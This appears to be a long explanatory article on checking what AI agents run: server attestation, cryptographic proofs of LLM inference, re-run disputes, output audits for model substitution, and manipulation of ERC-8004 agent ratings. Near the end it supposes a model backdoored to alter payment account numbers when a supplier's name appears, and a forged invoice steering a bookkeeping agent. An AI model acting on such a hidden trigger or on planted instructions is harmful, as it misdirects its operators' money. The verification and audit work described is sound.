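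PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box* reports that outsiders can audit the server programs, the lists of revoked items and the identities of authorised machines. It adds that the models and the system prompts (a model's standing instructions) are in the log but stay private. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), one of two outside audits, confirms that the log holds hashes of prompts. A reader of the log could see that Meta had changed a prompt, but not whether the new one told the model to leave something out of its summaries.

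The other audit, Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing*, rated several weaknesses as high severity. Outsiders couldn't rebuild the server images exactly, which hindered independent review. The system also didn't enforce the log's namespaces, the labels that show what each entry is for, so a server could presumably be accepted while running software that Meta had logged for another purpose. Finally, attestations weren't tied to Meta's own machines. The logged list of authorised machines looks like a response to that finding.

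Google's Private AI Compute also refuses connections when attestation fails. NCC Group (2025) reviewed how the system matches programs to a transparency log. However, the machines behind the user-facing server check each other against internal reference values, according to Google's technical brief. Users rely on Google's list of approved software for those connections, instead of a public one.

### What an operator can copy

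An operator can use the same procedure without Apple's hardware. It sets the rule before considering any particular agent, checks the server before releasing data, and refuses to release the data if the check fails for any reason.

The company considering the bookkeeping agent could decide in advance which versions of the agent's software it will accept. Its systems would then request a fresh attestation from the agent's server and encrypt the accounts only for a key that belongs to an accepted version. If the attestation was missing, out of date or unrecognized, the company would not send the accounts. Google Cloud offers client and server software that checks the server before the client sends any prompts.

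Accepting any software that appears in the log would be a poor rule for most operators. If anybody can add entries to a log, an attacker can list malicious software in it, so the operator has to specify a publisher it trusts or the exact versions it will accept. The rule works for Apple's devices because they also require Apple's approval.

The operator also has to be able to retire a version, since an append-only log keeps flawed releases forever. To give researchers time to examine new software, the operator might accept only versions that have been public for 30 days, but this would also delay urgent security fixes.

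Refusal by default will sometimes stop useful work. If the host updates the agent on the last day of the quarter and nobody has approved the new version, the bookkeeping stops. Staff will want a way to make a one-time exception for the server, and an attacker could exploit it.

Apple could impose its rule because it controls both the devices and the server software. A small company can't make a host publish its software, but it can decline to hire an agent whose host won't.

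### Approved servers can still give wrong answers

The phone's owner can't tell from any of these checks whether the summary of the contract is right. The phone finishes checking the server before the model starts writing, and EY's examination expressly excluded the accuracy of requests and the performance of Apple's AI services. The model on an approved server may be weak, and even a strong one can misread a clause.

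PCC also leaves little evidence for a later dispute. The log lists software releases, not individual requests, and the servers delete users' data after replying. That suits private questions, but if the bookkeeping agent ran this way and paid $40,000 to the wrong supplier, the company couldn't find out from the server what the agent had read. It would need its own copies of the requests and answers, or an action log kept elsewhere, and would have to protect the same sensitive data that PCC deletes.

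## Checking which model produced an output

Apple's check relies on sealed hardware to identify the software on a server. An operator whose host lacks that hardware needs another way to find out which model answered.

Suppose the company hired the bookkeeping agent because its host advertises Qwen2.5-32B, a language model with about 32 billion weights (the numbers a model learns in training) that anyone can download. A month later the agent starts booking invoices to the wrong accounts, and the company suspects that a cheaper model is doing some of the work. According to *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a host can save money by sending requests to a smaller model when its servers are busy, storing the weights less precisely, dropping part of a long document, or returning an old answer to a similar question. If the host buys its answers from a routing service, that service may have switched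 the model without the host knowing, a risk that Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes.

The company can ask for a mathematical proof, have somebody repeat the calculation, or compare the answers with those of other copies of the model.

### Turning a model into equations

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. For each token it multiplies long lists of numbers by its weights, layer after layer, and ends with a score for every possible next token. A proof of inference lets the company confirm that these weights turn its prompt into this reply, without redoing the calculation. A zero-knowledge proof also keeps the weights secret. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a system that can prove the replies of Qwen2.5-32B, though without hiding the weights. It takes four steps:

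1. Before taking any work, the host adds redundancy to the weights with an error-correcting code, builds a Merkle tree over the result and publishes the root. This commits the host to those weights.
2. A program converts the model to a version that uses only whole numbers, so that every step has exactly one right result.
3. The host answers the request with this version and then produces the proof.
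4. The company checks the proof against the root, the prompt and the reply.

Models usually pick each token at random from the likely ones. Sable derives the random choices from a number that the company supplies, so the host can't keep rerunning the model until it gets a reply it prefers.

Some steps, such as turning scores into probabilities, use functions that don't reduce to simple equations. The host commits to a table of valid inputs and outputs for such a function and proves that every pair it used is in the table. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) uses tables with 65,536 entries.

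Most of the remaining work consists of sums of products, which a method called sumcheck can verify. Take the weights 3, 1, 4 and 2 and the inputs 2, 1, 3 and 5. The host claims that multiplying them in pairs and adding the results gives 29. It splits both lists in half and uses a variable t to move from the first half to the second, so the weight 3 + t is 3 when t is 0 and 4 when t is 1:

```
weights:  3 + t,  1 + t
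inputs:   2 + t,  1 + 4t
g(t) = (3 + t)(2 + t) + (1 + t)(1 + 4t) = 7 + 10t + 5t²
```

The host sends the formula g. The company checks that g(0) + g(1) = 7 + 22 = 29, then picks a random value of t, say 10, and works out that g(10) = 607. The host now has to justify a claim about lists half as long, which is that the weights 13 and 11 combined with the inputs 12 and 41 give 607. The claim holds because 13 × 12 + 11 × 41 = 156 + 451 = 607.

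If the host had claimed 30, it would have needed a different formula, and two different formulas of this kind agree for at most two values of t. Sable picks t from about 2¹²⁴ possibilities, so a false total almost certainly leaves the host with a false claim about the shorter lists. Each round halves the lists, so a sum of a billion terms takes 30 rounds. At the end the company needs only one value derived from all the weights, and the host must show that this value agrees with the published root. The inputs came from the previous layer, so the proof works backwards through the layers to the prompt.

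The company doesn't have to be online for this. The host gets each "random" t by hashing everything it has sent so far, and anyone can repeat those hashes later.

Sable also has to prevent a subtler form of cheating. It calculates with remainders after division by a prime number of about two billion, so a wrong total that differs from the right one by exactly that prime would pass. Solberg therefore proves that every number stays within a size limit, so no total can reach the prime.

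### Proving times in 2026

In 2024 zkLLM became the first system to prove a language model with 13 billion parameters, according to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026). It took more than 13 minutes to prove 2,048 tokens. Another early system, zkPyTorch, took 150 seconds per token for a model with 8 billion parameters.

Sable proves 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one graphics chip, or about 23 milliseconds per token, and 16,384 tokens in about 398 seconds. FlashProve, which Anthropic and outside researchers released in November 2026, handles Llama 4 Maverick, a much larger model that uses only about 4% of its weights for any one token.

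| | zkLLM | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 13 billion | 32.5 billion | 400.7 billion |
| Proving time | 803 s for 2,048 tokens | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 223 s for 24 prompts of 1,024 tokens |
| Proof size | Under 200 kB | 134.8 MiB | About 18.8 MB per request |
| Hides the weights? | Yes | No | Yes |

The systems ran on different chips and prove different things. Solberg points out that FlashProve's default proof checks only the first token after the prompt. An optional mode checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard. Sable's proof would reveal that the host had cut a reply short, but neither FlashProve mode would.

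*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists a commercial system, Attestable, that produces proofs for a 31-billion-parameter model at 53 tokens a second. Its speed is close to Sable's, and its proofs are far smaller, at 4.4 to 7.9 MiB.

Proving a reply still takes much longer than producing it. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a reply as its server takes to produce it, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times. According to Xia and colleagues, this is partly because a proof has to account for every intermediate value, which can take up far more space than the model, and partly because the arithmetic doesn't suit chips built for low-precision multiplication. In June 2026 *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* called such systems early-stage infrastructure,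 which still seems fair for a host that has to prove every reply.

The company can choose some replies at random after receiving them and ask the host for proofs of only those. If another model wrote a tenth of the replies, 29 random checks would catch at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.9²⁹, or about 95%. Solberg estimates that a proof for a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents, so 29 would cost $1.86. The company's computer would need about 19 seconds to check each one. The company should treat a missing proof as a failed check, because otherwise the host could claim technical trouble whenever the other model wrote the reply.

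Only a little of this belongs on a public chain. The host records the root of the weights there before it starts work, and can later record the hash of any proof it wants to show future customers.

### What the published root stands for

A proof links the reply to a root, but the company still has to know which model the root represents. If the model is open, the company can download the weights, convert them with Solberg's program and compute the root itself.

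The converted model differs slightly from the original. Solberg found that its most likely next token differed from the original's at 13.7% of positions in a standard text. It scored 81.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 83.2% for the original, and it scored 0.6 points lower than the original on school maths problems. The host has to tell customers that it serves this version.

If a model is secret, outsiders can't match the root to a named model, so the proof shows only that the host used the weights it committed to. Song cites an attack called Hollow-LLM, in which a network that looks large contains weights that make most of the calculation trivial. The host could commit to such a model, charge for a large one and still produce valid proofs.

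If a model's weights are secret, the proof also has to avoid revealing them. According to Solberg, about 20,000 Sable proofs would reveal a closed model's weights. FlashProve prevents this, though one commitment can be used for at most 688,127 batches.

Song's FlashProve-Next is meant to avoid conversion altogether. The host runs its model as usual and afterwards proves a random sample of the steps, with an allowance for rounding. At the default settings, a host could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every reply and still pass. Song argues that real cheating usually affects more of the computation, since sending a request to a smaller model makes every step wrong. Lowering the limit on undetected cheating to 10% would make a proof take about 6.6 times as much work. The method is also less mature. Song's main test on full replies used a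 model with only 0.6 billion parameters, and proving took roughly 103 times as long as answering.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) checks even less, following a few random paths through the network. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the host needed 5.8 milliseconds to commit to all the intermediate values, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a proof for the same model. The proofs were larger, at about 3.4 MB compared with zkLLM's 183 kB, and one check can miss a small change. The method suits a customer who sends thousands of requests and can check many of them.

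Sable and FlashProve rely on hashes and error-correcting codes. Wang's system and zkLLM use elliptic curves, so the doubts that arose about those curves in December 2026 may affect their proofs too.

### Re-running a request with money at stake

Running a request a second time costs about as much as running it once, which is far cheaper than a proof. Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026), in *EigenAI*, describe a platform that does this only if somebody objects. It uses EigenLayer, a system on Ethereum in which people pledge deposits as security for other services. The host pledges a deposit too, and a disputed request goes through these steps:

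1. The company signs a request that fixes the model, the software, the type of graphics chip, the driver version and the random seed.
2. The host runs the request and signs a receipt containing hashes of the request and the reply.
3. It encrypts the request and the reply and publishes them with the receipt on EigenDA, a public storage network.
4. During a fixed period, the company or anyone else can file a challenge.
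5. The system draws a committee of verifiers, weighted by their deposits. Each one decrypts the request inside sealed hardware, runs it again and compares the two replies byte by byte.
6. If at least two-thirds of the committee find a match, the reply stands. Otherwise, the host forfeits deposit money and the committee's majority reply replaces the host's.

If nobody files a challenge in time, the reply becomes final even if the wrong model wrote it. The deposit therefore deters cheating only if somebody is likely to check. Suppose the host saves one cent each time it uses a cheaper model, and verifiers re-run one request in 10,000. The host must risk losing more than $100 for cheating to be unprofitable on average. Strangers can't pick out suspicious replies, because the texts are encrypted. They can order random re-runs, which Alves and colleagues call light audits, but somebody has to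 pay for them, and a host that fails one loses no money.

Alves and colleagues write that one honest verifier is enough to detect fraud, but punishing it relies on their assumption that honest verifiers hold at least two-thirds of the deposits. Under the voting rule, an honest host also loses money if more than a third of the committee reports a mismatch.

Privacy depends on the sealed hardware. Each verifier's machine assembles the private key that decrypts EigenAI's requests. In the published design, anyone who broke into one of those machines could read every request encrypted for that key, including those nobody had challenged. For a company's accounts, this may be a bigger worry than a substituted model.

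### When honest machines disagree

A byte-by-byte comparison works only if the same request always gives the same reply, and ordinary AI servers don't guarantee that. Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. With four digits, 1,000 + 0.4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 1,000. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 1,000 + 0.8 rounds to 1,001.

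Different chips split long sums in different ways, and even a single chip may change the order of addition when it handles more requests at once. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which token scores highest when two are nearly tied. The rest of the reply then continues from a different token, so a byte-by-byte check would wrongly flag an honest host.

EigenAI makes the calculation repeatable by fixing the chip type and software and using its own routines, which always add numbers in the same order, however many requests the chip is handling. *Vosti* (2026) presents an engine whose design supports a formal proof that the scores depend only on the model's configuration and the text so far. However, Song reports that the library of repeatable operations used by Verde, another dispute system, slows some calculations on a single chip by 58 to 98%. Repeatability also requires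 verifiers to match the host's setup, so a verifier with a newer chip can't take part.

The alternative is to accept small differences. In TOPLOC, as Song describes it, the host records some of the largest values from the model's last layer, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 33 kB for 4,096 tokens. A verifier runs the same model on the prompt and finished reply, then checks that its values are close enough to the recorded ones. This is faster than generating the reply again because the model can process existing text all at once. Solberg's server takes about 1.3 seconds to process a prompt of roughly 4,000 tokens, but would need almost 19 seconds to generate a 500-token reply.

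*DiFR* (2025) offers two versions. In the simpler one, the verifier uses the host's random seed and checks how often the host's tokens differ from those its own copy of the model would have chosen. A reliable verdict requires 5,000 to 10,000 tokens and applies to the whole batch, so the company might learn that something was wrong with a week of bookkeeping, but not which invoices the other model had handled. In the other version, the host also supplies compressed values from inside the model. The verifier can then detect small reductions in precision using a single token, without the host's seed.

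Tolerances make it harder to take someone's deposit. When outputs repeat exactly, a mismatch means that someone cheated or used the wrong setup. A tolerance requires the parties to agree beforehand how much difference counts as fraud, and a strict threshold will sometimes penalize an honest host. All these methods also require the verifier to have the weights and the full prompt, so a customer of a closed model can't run the checks alone.

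### The Gaia experiment

On the Gaia network, people run open models on their own computers and serve them to the public. These computers, called nodes, form groups whose operators promise to run the same model, and a popular group can have more than a thousand nodes. *Trust, But Verify* (Yuan, Campoy and colleagues, April 2025) proposes finding nodes that run a different model by asking every node in a group the same questions and looking for answers that stand out.

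They had rejected proofs as impractical, partly because zkLLM took 13 minutes to prove a reply and used about 100 times the computing power needed to generate it. Proving time has since fallen much further than the extra computing power required. They also argued that anyone could fake a proof for an open model, but this doesn't apply to a system like Sable, whose security doesn't depend on keeping the weights secret. A host could produce the proof on somebody else's machine, but it would still have to calculate the real model's reply.

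The researchers ran Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 2 27B on separate nodes. They asked each model 20 factual questions, such as who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*, 25 times each, which gave 1,500 answers. Another model turned each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers, with similar lists for answers that have similar meanings.

Yuan and colleagues report that the distance between different models' average answers was 32 to 65 times the scatter of one model's answers. This ratio is misleading because, by the paper's formulas, the distance adds up the differences across all 1,536 numbers, whereas the scatter is an average per number. Multiplying the scatter by √1,536, or about 39, puts it on the same scale. Llama's scatter of 0.0062 then becomes 0.24, which is more than the average distance of 0.16 between the two Gemma models. A single answer is therefore weak evidence of which model wrote it.

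The experiment suggests that repeating the questions can help tell these three models apart. Even with Llama's scatter, two averages of 25 answers from the same model would typically differ by about 0.07 by chance, while the different models were 0.16 to 0.31 apart on average.

A second test gave Gemma 2 9B two sets of reference documents, one about Paris and one about London. The average distance was 0.086. If the reported scatter of 0.0072 is typical, chance alone would produce a distance of about 0.08, so this test is much less convincing than the claimed ratio of 5 to 26 suggests.

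Neither test included two honest nodes running the same model on different hardware, so the researchers didn't measure how much honest hosts differ. They also didn't test a node that used the wrong model for only some of its answers.

Under the proposed rules, validators approved by Gaia's governing organisation would question the nodes and post signed, temporarily encrypted results on EigenDA. Every 12 hours, a randomly chosen validator would combine the results and flag nodes that were slow, faulty or unusual. A flagged node could lose its rewards, its place in the group or, for malicious behaviour, its deposit.

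This method assumes that most nodes are honest, because it can show only which nodes differ from the rest. If 600 nodes out of 1,000 switched to a cheaper model, the 400 honest ones would appear to be cheating. One party could cause this by running hundreds of nodes under Sybil identities. The company may also have nothing to compare its bookkeeping agent with, if no other host offers the same model with the same instructions.

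### Comparing replies with one's own copy

Later work on checking replies relies on the auditor's own copy of the model instead of an honest majority. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares one reply from the host with many from the auditor's copy. It also warns that a host may recognise unusual test questions and send only those to the real model. For example, a host would easily spot quiz questions sent to a bookkeeping agent.

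The newest method, *API-TAIL* (2026) by TokenRhythm Technologies, can use ordinary requests. It uses the auditor's copy of the model to calculate how improbable each reply is. Honest hosts use different levels of randomness and add their own instructions, which can make all their replies somewhat more or less probable. The audit corrects for this by adjusting the whole batch once, then counts the replies that are still very improbable.

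On 26 honest services, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. The researchers also simulated hosts that used another model for a tenth of their replies. With 200 requests, the audit caught these hosts at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model and settings. The requests cost less than 16 cents, and the scoring took two to eight minutes on one graphics chip. In a comparison under one of the two request settings, the 2025 test caught none of the hosts that used another model for a tenth of their replies.

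The audit in *API-TAIL* missed one substitute almost completely. Hosts advertised Qwen3.8-27B but answered some requests with the previous version, served by its own developer with ordinary user settings. The audit caught none of the hosts that did this for a tenth of their replies, and only 7% of those that did it for a quarter. A host could save money by staying on last year's model, and the company probably wouldn't find out from this audit.

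### Comparing the methods

| Method | Extra cost | Delay | Who needs the weights? | What the company still relies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sable proof | 6.4 cents per 4,096 tokens | About 2 minutes, including the check | The host, but the proofs gradually leak them | The proof software and the right root |
| FlashProve proof | 70 to 95 times the work of answering | Minutes per batch | The host | The same, and the host's word for a secret model |
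| EigenAI re-run | One run per verifier, if challenged | Until the challenge period ends | The host and the verifiers | A challenger, honest deposits and sealed hardware |
| *DiFR*, simpler version | Processing the text once more | Until there are 5,000 to 10,000 tokens | The host and the verifier | The verifier and the chosen tolerance |
| Gaia comparison | Repeated questions to every node | Up to 12 hours | Every host | An honest majority |
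| *API-TAIL* | Under 16 cents and a few minutes of computing | Until there are 200 replies | The host and the auditor | Good calibration, and a substitute that isn't too similar |

Sealed hardware is another option. It takes up between 3 and 15% of a chip's capacity in Song's figures, much less than a proof does, but it requires trusting the chip's maker and whoever has the machine.

It makes sense to start with the text audit, because it is the only method in the table that the company could use without the host's consent. The company would first have to calibrate the audit for Qwen2.5-32B, which the researchers didn't test. If the result looked suspicious, the company could ask for proofs of some past replies, but only if the host had served the whole-number version from the start. A $40,000 payment may justify a proof every time, because the agent can wait two minutes before sending the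 money.

A host could publish good test results in a registry of agents, where they would help later customers. But a passed test covers only the replies somebody checked, and the host can change the model the next day.

### A valid proof of a wrong payment

Even if the company has a perfect proof that Qwen2.5-32B read its prompt and replied with an instruction to pay $40,000 to a certain account, the instruction may still be wrong. The version of the model that Solberg can prove answers about 18% of the MMLU questions incorrectly, and each wrong answer could come with a valid proof. Re-running the request would give the same wrong answer, and many honest nodes could agree on it.

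The prompt may be deceptive too. If a fraudster sent the agent a forged invoice, the proof still shows that the model processed it correctly. The host may also have added its own instructions, and a proof that hides the prompt would hide those as well.

Identifying the model also doesn't make it safe. Somebody could have trained it to change the account number whenever a certain supplier's name appears. If the company had chosen that model and the host ran it faithfully, the check would pass even when the money went to the wrong account.

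## ERC-8004: a public registry of agents and their ratings

ERC-8004 is a proposed Ethereum standard for a public registry in which any agent can have an entry, almost anyone can rate it, and its host can't delete a bad rating. These ratings could help a company choose an agent, because a host can pass every technical check and still have many unhappy customers. If the company asks the host for references, the host will pick the flattering ones.

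De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed the standard, *ERC-8004*, in August 2025. They work at the wallet maker MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation and Google, according to Ethernal, a blockchain software company. The contracts went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and are now on more than 20 other chains. The standard was still officially a draft in July 2026, according to 0G Labs (2026), which had recently added it to its own blockchain.

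### What the three registries hold

| Registry | On the chain | In outside files | On main networks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The agent's number, the account that holds the entry, a link to the registration file | Name, description, services | Since January 2026 |
| Reputation | The reviewer's account, a number, tags | Comments, task details, any proof of payment | Since January 2026 |
| Validation | A hash of the work to check, the validator's account, an answer from 0 to 100 | The work itself and the evidence | Not by May 2026 |

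An agent's entry in the Identity Registry is a non-fungible token (NFT), a unique item that one account holds and can transfer to another. It links to a registration file that describes the agent and lists the internet addresses where others can reach it. If the file is on an ordinary website, the host can rewrite it without leaving a trace on the chain. If the file is stored in the entry itself or on IPFS, a storage network that addresses each file by its hash, any change requires a new, public transaction.

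Nobody checks the name in the file, so an impostor could register as a well-known accounting firm and list the firm's real website. De Rossi and colleagues left it to users to confirm that a web domain and an agent belong together.

The ratings belong to the entry, so they transfer with it. A host could build up a good record and sell the entry to somebody who runs different software under the same number. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) counted 1,961 transfers in the first two weeks, involving 1,816 of the first 10,000 agents, though some of these may be platforms passing entries on to their customers. Transfers are public, so the company could ignore any rating from before the latest transfer. But if the seller handed over the account's private key instead, no transfer would appear.

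A rating is a number with one or two tags, such as "quality" or "uptime". Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* (2026) lists the other fields, which include the service's address and an optional link to an outside file, with the file's hash. Reviewers can revoke their ratings, and anyone can respond to a rating. For example, the host might respond to show that it gave a refund.

The Validation Registry records checks on particular pieces of work. The host asks a validator to check a job, for example by running it again or verifying a proof, and the validator posts its answer. Because the host chooses the validator, a score of 100 could come from the host's own second account. The company would have to know who the validator was before it could rely on the score.

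In April, Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026) listed the validation registry as running only on test networks, with every main network pending while a working group finished the procedure for sealed hardware. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, found none on the main networks of Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) or Base by 13 May. When 0G Labs adopted the standard in June, it deployed only the other two registries. In the standard's discussion thread, also called *ERC-8004*, one developer describes a validator on Base's test network that lets anyone challenge a job for at least 24 hours and then posts a score of 100 or 0. For now, an operator with real money at stake can consult only identities and ratings.

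### Who may rate an agent

The rules for leaving a rating have become much looser since the first draft.

| Version | Who can rate an agent | Where the rating goes |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | A registered customer whom the agent has authorised | A file that the customer publishes, with only the authorisation on the chain |
| Second draft | Any account with a permission signed by the agent's side | On the chain, as a score from 0 to 100 |
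| Contracts in use | Any account except the agent's registered owner or manager | On the chain, as any number from −10³⁸ to 10³⁸ |

In the second draft, published on Ethereum's standards site, the signed permission named the customer's account, set an expiry date and limited how many ratings the customer could leave. This was a weak safeguard because a host could sign permissions for customers it had invented and refuse one to a real customer who seemed likely to complain. The draft included a warning that fake (Sybil) identities could still inflate an agent's reputation.

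A commenter in the *ERC-8004* thread proposed dropping the requirement for the host's permission to post feedback, arguing that it inhibited feedback without solving the Sybil problem. The contracts now in use don't require permission. This lets unhappy customers post ratings freely, but it also lets rivals post bad ratings for an agent they have never hired.

The ban on rating one's own agent applies only to the accounts registered as the agent's owner or manager, so the host can easily get around it by rating the agent from a new account.

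### Who has registered

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on Ethereum, BSC and Base from launch to 13 May 2026. They replayed later changes to find each agent's current registration file, then tried to fetch it. They also collected payments of the type made with x402, a protocol that lets agents pay small sums for individual requests. x402 payments are usually made in USDC, a token worth one dollar.

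| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| No link to a file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with a rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |

Of 173,473 registered agents, roughly 12,000 had a valid file that declared a service. The researchers counted declared services whether or not they worked, although the abstract calls them live. The count may also leave out some working agents, because a file had to match the standard's format exactly. On Base, a quarter of agents had a file that failed this test.

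The number of registrations is also a poor guide to the number of hosts. On one count, 49,187 agents, almost all on BSC, shared the description "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent with on-chain reputation". An account associated with one platform on Base received 6,975 entries and transferred nearly all of them to other accounts. Registering a name for later use is legitimate, so an empty entry isn't a sign of fraud. But most agents whose files arrived after registration got them within a day, so an entry that has been empty for a month will probably stay empty.

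Many of these empty entries have ratings. On Base, 11,800 of the 28,592 rated agents had no link to a file at the end of the study, so the registry did not show what the reviewers had rated.

Other counts give similarly low figures for use of the registry. OB-David's *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* examined 34,019 agents registered on Ethereum by 9 June and found that about 95% had no ratings, the same share as in Xiong and colleagues' data. Liu studied the first 10,000 agents on Ethereum, all registered within eight hours on launch day. Of these, 2,144 had a link to a file, but Liu could retrieve and read only 72 of the files. Mafrur and Khusumanegara's *From Agent Identity to Agent Economy* (2026) found that 67 of the 10,000 agents had a declared service, and 19 of those also had ratings and entries on other chains. It used Liu's data, so it doesn't independently confirm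 Liu's findings.

*The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent count, 386,665 agents and 527,270 ratings on 26 chains on 3 August. It found fewer agents on Ethereum and Base than Xiong and colleagues had found almost three months earlier, and only 11,705 ratings on BSC, where they had found 29,444. Its totals come from a public summary service, whereas Xiong and colleagues read the chains' own event records, so comparing the two counts can't show how fast the registry is growing. In both, most of the ratings are on Base.

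### Ratings on different scales

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions for relying on an agent's average rating:

- The ratings measure the same thing on the same scale.
- A few dishonest reviewers can't move the average wherever they want.
- Each rating comes from a real dealing with the agent that others can verify.
- Manipulating the average costs more than anyone could gain from it.

The average of all ratings in the current registry fails all four.

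The ratings have no common scale because the registry was deliberately designed to accept quality scores, yes-or-no answers, response times and dollar revenues in the same field. Suppose one customer gives the bookkeeping agent 95 out of 100 for quality, a monitoring program enters 1 to show that the agent is reachable, and another program enters a response time of 800 milliseconds. The average is about 299. If the agent slows to 1,400 milliseconds, its average rises to about 499.

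The designers' answer is to average only ratings with the same tag, which would help if everyone used the tags the same way. On Ethereum, however, the 19 ratings tagged "review" had a median of 4, and at least a quarter were 86 or higher, so some reviewers were evidently marking out of five and others out of 100. On Base, 730 ratings above 100 were revenue figures. All 2,946 ratings tagged "trade" there were zero, which might mean that every trade failed or that the reviewers' software always entered a zero.

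### Moving an average from 60 to 90

Suppose nine customers have rated the bookkeeping agent, giving it an average of 60, and the company considers only agents that average at least 90. The host wants to raise the average to 90 by adding false ratings from a new account.

With n ratings that average m, one more rating of x changes the average to (nm + x) / (n + 1). To reach a target T, the host solves for x:

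```
x = (n + 1) × T − n × m
  = 10 × 90 − 9 × 60
  = 360
```

The contract accepts a rating of 360, so one entry is enough.

If the company counts any rating above 100 as 100, the host needs more false ratings, 27 in total. The nine real ratings are each 30 points below the target, which adds up to 270 points, and each false rating of 100 is 10 points above it.

Without a cap on the size of a rating, more honest ratings don't protect an agent's average. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. A cap makes a long record harder to spoil, but few agents have a long record. Among ratings that appeared to use a 100-point scale, the typical agent on each chain needed just one more rating of 100 to reach an average of 90, and between 68 and 88% of agents needed five or fewer.

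Xiong and colleagues recommend using the median or a trimmed mean (an average that leaves out the highest and lowest values). How much a median helps depends on the attack. If the nine ratings are 40, 45, 50, 55, 60, 65, 70, 75 and 80, their mean and median are both 60, and adding the entry of 360 raises the median only to 62.5.

If the host adds nine ratings of 100, though, there are 18 ratings, the middle two are 80 and 100, and the median is 90. The host therefore needs nine false ratings to reach the threshold with a median, compared with 27 with the capped average. One absurd rating has little effect on a median, but false ratings can shift it substantially once there are about as many of them as real ones. A capped average can be harder to manipulate when the threshold is close to the cap. In this example, the host needs more false ratings with the capped average than with the median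 to reach any threshold well above 80.

Either way, the company should limit how much one reviewer counts. On Base, the researchers found a reviewer who had rated the same agent 1,181 times. If each account counted only once, the host would need nine accounts instead of one to move the median, which is still not many.

### Ratings without evidence of a job

A reviewer can link a rating to a file that contains proof of payment or identifies the task. The contract doesn't require this file or check its contents. Xiong and colleagues found neither kind of evidence for 98.7% of ratings on Ethereum, 99.3% on Base and 100% on BSC.

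Real customers may not bother to attach proof, so the researchers also checked whether Base's reviewers had paid anybody. Only 6.2% of them had sent USDC during the study through the type of transfer that x402 uses, and they wrote 5.1% of the ratings. The rest can't have paid for the agent's work through x402 in USDC from the accounts they used for reviewing, but they could have paid by card, in another token or from a different account, or used a free service. The test therefore shows that few ratings followed an x402 payment, but it is weaker evidence that few followed any real use of the agent.

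The few ratings with proof are also hard to interpret. On Base, 669 ratings cited the identifier of an x402 payment, and the identifiers led to real transactions. All but one of the payments went to the same escrow contract, which belongs to a marketplace for agents and holds customers' money until the work is done. The payment into escrow doesn't identify the job, and the marketplace later pays an address that isn't the wallet in the agent's entry. So someone reading the chain can see that the reviewer paid, but can't tell whether the rated agent got the money.

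### What a false rating costs

A reviewer pays only the chain's transaction fee. The median fee per rating was 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BSC and 0.27 cents on Base. The 27 ratings that lift the bookkeeping agent over the threshold would cost about $1.49 on Ethereum and 7 cents on Base. Even if ratings were limited to between 0 and 100, a rival would need only 171 zeros, costing 46 cents on Base, to push the average of the agent that has 1,552 ratings below 90.

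To estimate what an attacker might gain, Xiong and colleagues added up the x402 payments they could trace to individual agents on Base. Among agents that had received any, the median total was 70 cents, 259 times the cost of one rating. This is only a rough guide because past income isn't the same as what a false rating would bring in. Jin and colleagues also found that payments were small, with 11.64 million x402 payments on Base in 30 days averaging 5.5 cents each. At these prices, choosing an agent carefully may not be worth the effort. A company about to give an agent access to a $40,000 payment has far more at stake, but the false ratings would cost the host no more.

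### Reviewers with the same first funder

A new account can't pay transaction fees until someone sends it some of the chain's currency, and anyone can see who sent it first. Xiong and colleagues used these first transfers to look for reviewers controlled by the same party. If account A was the first to fund B, and B was the first to fund C, they put B and C in the same group. They did this across all three chains and flagged reviewers whose funding traced back to the same account, ignoring cases where the first funder was a contract.

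| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no rating left after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Removing the flagged ratings left about 6,000 of the 34,461 rated agents with any rating at all.

Some of the behaviour the researchers found is very hard to explain innocently. One party on Base funded 80 accounts through a contract. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 never made another transaction. The basic rule skips funding that comes from a contract, so it would have missed this group. They found it by checking who had triggered the contract.

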